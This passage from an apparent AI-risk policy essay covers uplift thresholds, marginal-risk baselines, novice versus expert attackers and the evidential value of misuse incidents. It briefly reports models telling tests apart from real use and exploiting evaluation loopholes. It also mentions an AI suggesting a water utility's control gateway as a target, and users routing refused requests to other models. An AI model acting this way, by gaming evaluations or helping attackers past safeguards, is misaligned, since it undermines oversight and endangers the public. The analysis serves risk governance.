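Counterfactual uplift is closest to what a threshold is for, because it measures what the model adds. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask whether a model increases the harm its users can do, and not only whether it ever produces dangerous text. The main difficulty is speed, since trials take months and developers release new models much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

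U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + ... + βn × BMn

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set limit. This plan is sensible, but there are too few comparable trials today to estimate the weights. A formula fitted to written tests would probably also have predicted a larger effect than Active Site found in the laboratory.

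Unaided capability is much quicker to test and requires no control group or assumptions about what people could do without AI. If a model can complete a harmful task alone, anyone with full access can have it do the task, whatever their skill. But a model's answers can be good without making people much more capable. In Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the model's instructions in every weapons field were sometimes rated expert-level by experts, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one field.

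A low score on an unaided test doesn't rule out danger either, because a person may supply the one step the model can't do, and the test may understate what the model can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Unaided tests therefore work best as a first screen. A developer can strengthen safeguards as soon as a model scores high, and relax them only if a trial large enough to detect a dangerous effect finds none.

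Task shares and other incident evidence concern real attackers with real targets and their own reasons to persist, which studies with paid volunteers can only approximate. Incidents can also reveal behavior that few researchers would have thought to test, such as an AI suggesting a water utility's control gateway as a target. However, incidents lack a comparison case in which the attacker had no AI. A task share is useful for deciding which cases to investigate, but a threshold of, say, 50 percent would flag a lot of harmless automation and miss a novice who needed only one answer from the AI.

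### Whether the baseline should include other AI models

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines that developers can use. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

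As of October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause with more conditions, which required it to confirm the competitor's position rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

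A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a developer who refuses it loses legitimate customers and protects nobody. Some of the incidents support this. For example, the operator of the covert platform for virologists sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Williams and colleagues reply that the argument holds for misuse only under certain conditions:

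- Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

The Mexican case casts doubt on the third condition, because the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and passed the results to Claude as new tasks. A developer would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and developers already find it hard to assess their own.

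Even if every assessment is accurate, total risk can grow large when each model is compared only with those already available. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3 percent without AI, and each developer accepts any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current risk. If ten releases each add the full 0.1 points, the risk reaches 1.3 percent, though every developer followed the rule. A limit of 0.3 points above the pre-AI level would have ruled out the fourth release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise undetected in this way when baselines shift. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards could also decline suddenly, if one careless developer gives all the others permission to lower theirs.

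The problem gets worse when several developers could each cause the same disaster. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an AI developer to a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month. The post argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this acceptable. One reader objected that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. The author replied with a counterexample in which three developers each pose an independent 80 percent risk. The total risk is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one developer it would still be 96 percent, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total.

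Courts have dealt with this kind of causation before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the disease, yet some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable.

A developer should report both the pre-AI and post-AI figures, because they measure different things. The post-AI figure is an estimate of what one release changes, given what everyone else has done. The pre-AI figure is the better basis for a threshold, because it measures how dangerous the capability is and does not shrink when a competitor is careless. A developer could still consider the post-AI figure when choosing safeguards, provided the developer admits that the threshold has been crossed.

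Open-weight models need stricter treatment because nobody can recall them, whereas a provider can withdraw a closed model within hours if the total risk proves too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other available models as one input, but rejects basing the decision to release an open-weight model on its marginal risk over the previous one. Under that approach, each release would permanently raise the baseline for the next.

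### Novices or experts

There are far more novices than experts, so even a small rise in novices' chance of success can create many new capable attackers. But experts start closer to success and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model earlier. A developer who tests only novices could then learn of the danger late. Past attackers were not all novices. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was a US government biodefence researcher.

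Righetti's central estimates let us compare these arguments. Multiplying his figures for each group gives the shares of the risk before and after AI reaches the level he describes. These shares are approximate because he obtained his own totals by simulation.

| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus, before → after | Share of the risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 70% → 18% |
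| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 23% → 63% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 8% → 19% |

On these figures, both sides are partly right, because experts account for most of the risk today and people with some scientific education account for most of the increase. If willingness to try doesn't change, a one-point rise in the percentage of STEM graduates who would succeed adds six or seven times as much risk as the same rise among PhDs. People with no relevant education add less risk despite their numbers, because Righetti assumes that few of them could succeed or would try. The estimates of willingness are the weakest inputs, because nobody can measure them well. He assumes that, without AI, about three in ten million PhDs and three in a hundred million STEM graduates would try in a given year.

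Experts become more important again if AI helps with discovery. When Righetti adds an AI that can identify new viruses with epidemic potential, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year, mainly because the worst viruses would be deadlier. The six subject experts' median estimate rose from 7,000 to 68,000. A trial in which novices follow known procedures would not measure this increase.

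For cyberattacks, there is less reason to favour either group. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between attackers' skill and the rise in risk. Novices gained more in RAND's hacking trial, but skilled teams seemed to gain more in the large competition. Developers therefore can't assume a result for one group holds for the other.

Testing both groups is difficult because experts are scarce and differ a great deal in experience. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. They can then compare each expert's two results, so a small group can provide useful evidence about time saved or errors avoided. Studying rare successes would still require many participants.

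### What incidents can establish

An incident can show that a model has crossed a threshold, most easily when the threshold concerns unaided performance. If logs and victims' records prove that a model broke into many hardened systems after receiving only a goal, investigators can conclude that it has that ability without a control group. For an uplift threshold, they must also show that the attacker would have failed without the model. The best evidence would be a record of the attacker failing repeatedly at a step before succeeding with the model's help. Even then, one success can't establish that the model helps reliably, which Amazon's threshold requires.

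The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence, especially for rare catastrophes. With Righetti's figures, the chance of five years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 99.3 percent at the baseline risk and 94.9 percent if AI has reached the level he describes. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI had reached that level should still think the chance is 49 percent after five years without such an epidemic. For common crimes, the absence of incidents is stronger evidence, but only if investigators would notice AI's involvement. If they notice it in 5 percent of cases, there is a 36 percent chance that they will miss it in all of the first 20.

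Incidents can also supply the parts of the expected-harm formula that trials leave out. Murray and colleagues found little data on how many attackers there are or how often they try, and attackers mostly reveal successful attacks. AI providers also see some of the failures, so they could publish how many separate actors attempted each kind of misuse in a quarter, how often each tried and how many got further than in earlier attempts. Changes in detection would distort the trend, as they may have in Anthropic's sample of banned accounts, but even rough counts would be better than guesses about how willing attackers are.

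Real misuse should therefore prompt developers to reassess a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes new tests after material changes to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. These triggers all depend on the developer's actions. But a model can also become more dangerous when attackers build better scaffolding for it or learn to use it well, and an incident may be the first sign of that.

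The most informative cases would involve models that a developer had judged to be below a threshold, because these cases test that judgement directly. The influenza researcher, for example, used two of Anthropic's weaker models after safeguards on stronger ones blocked the work. Under an incident trigger, Anthropic would have had to repeat its biology tests on those two models, using the researcher's prompts and a comparison group of scientists with similar experience. The result might well have confirmed that the help was mostly clerical, but outsiders would not have had to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone.
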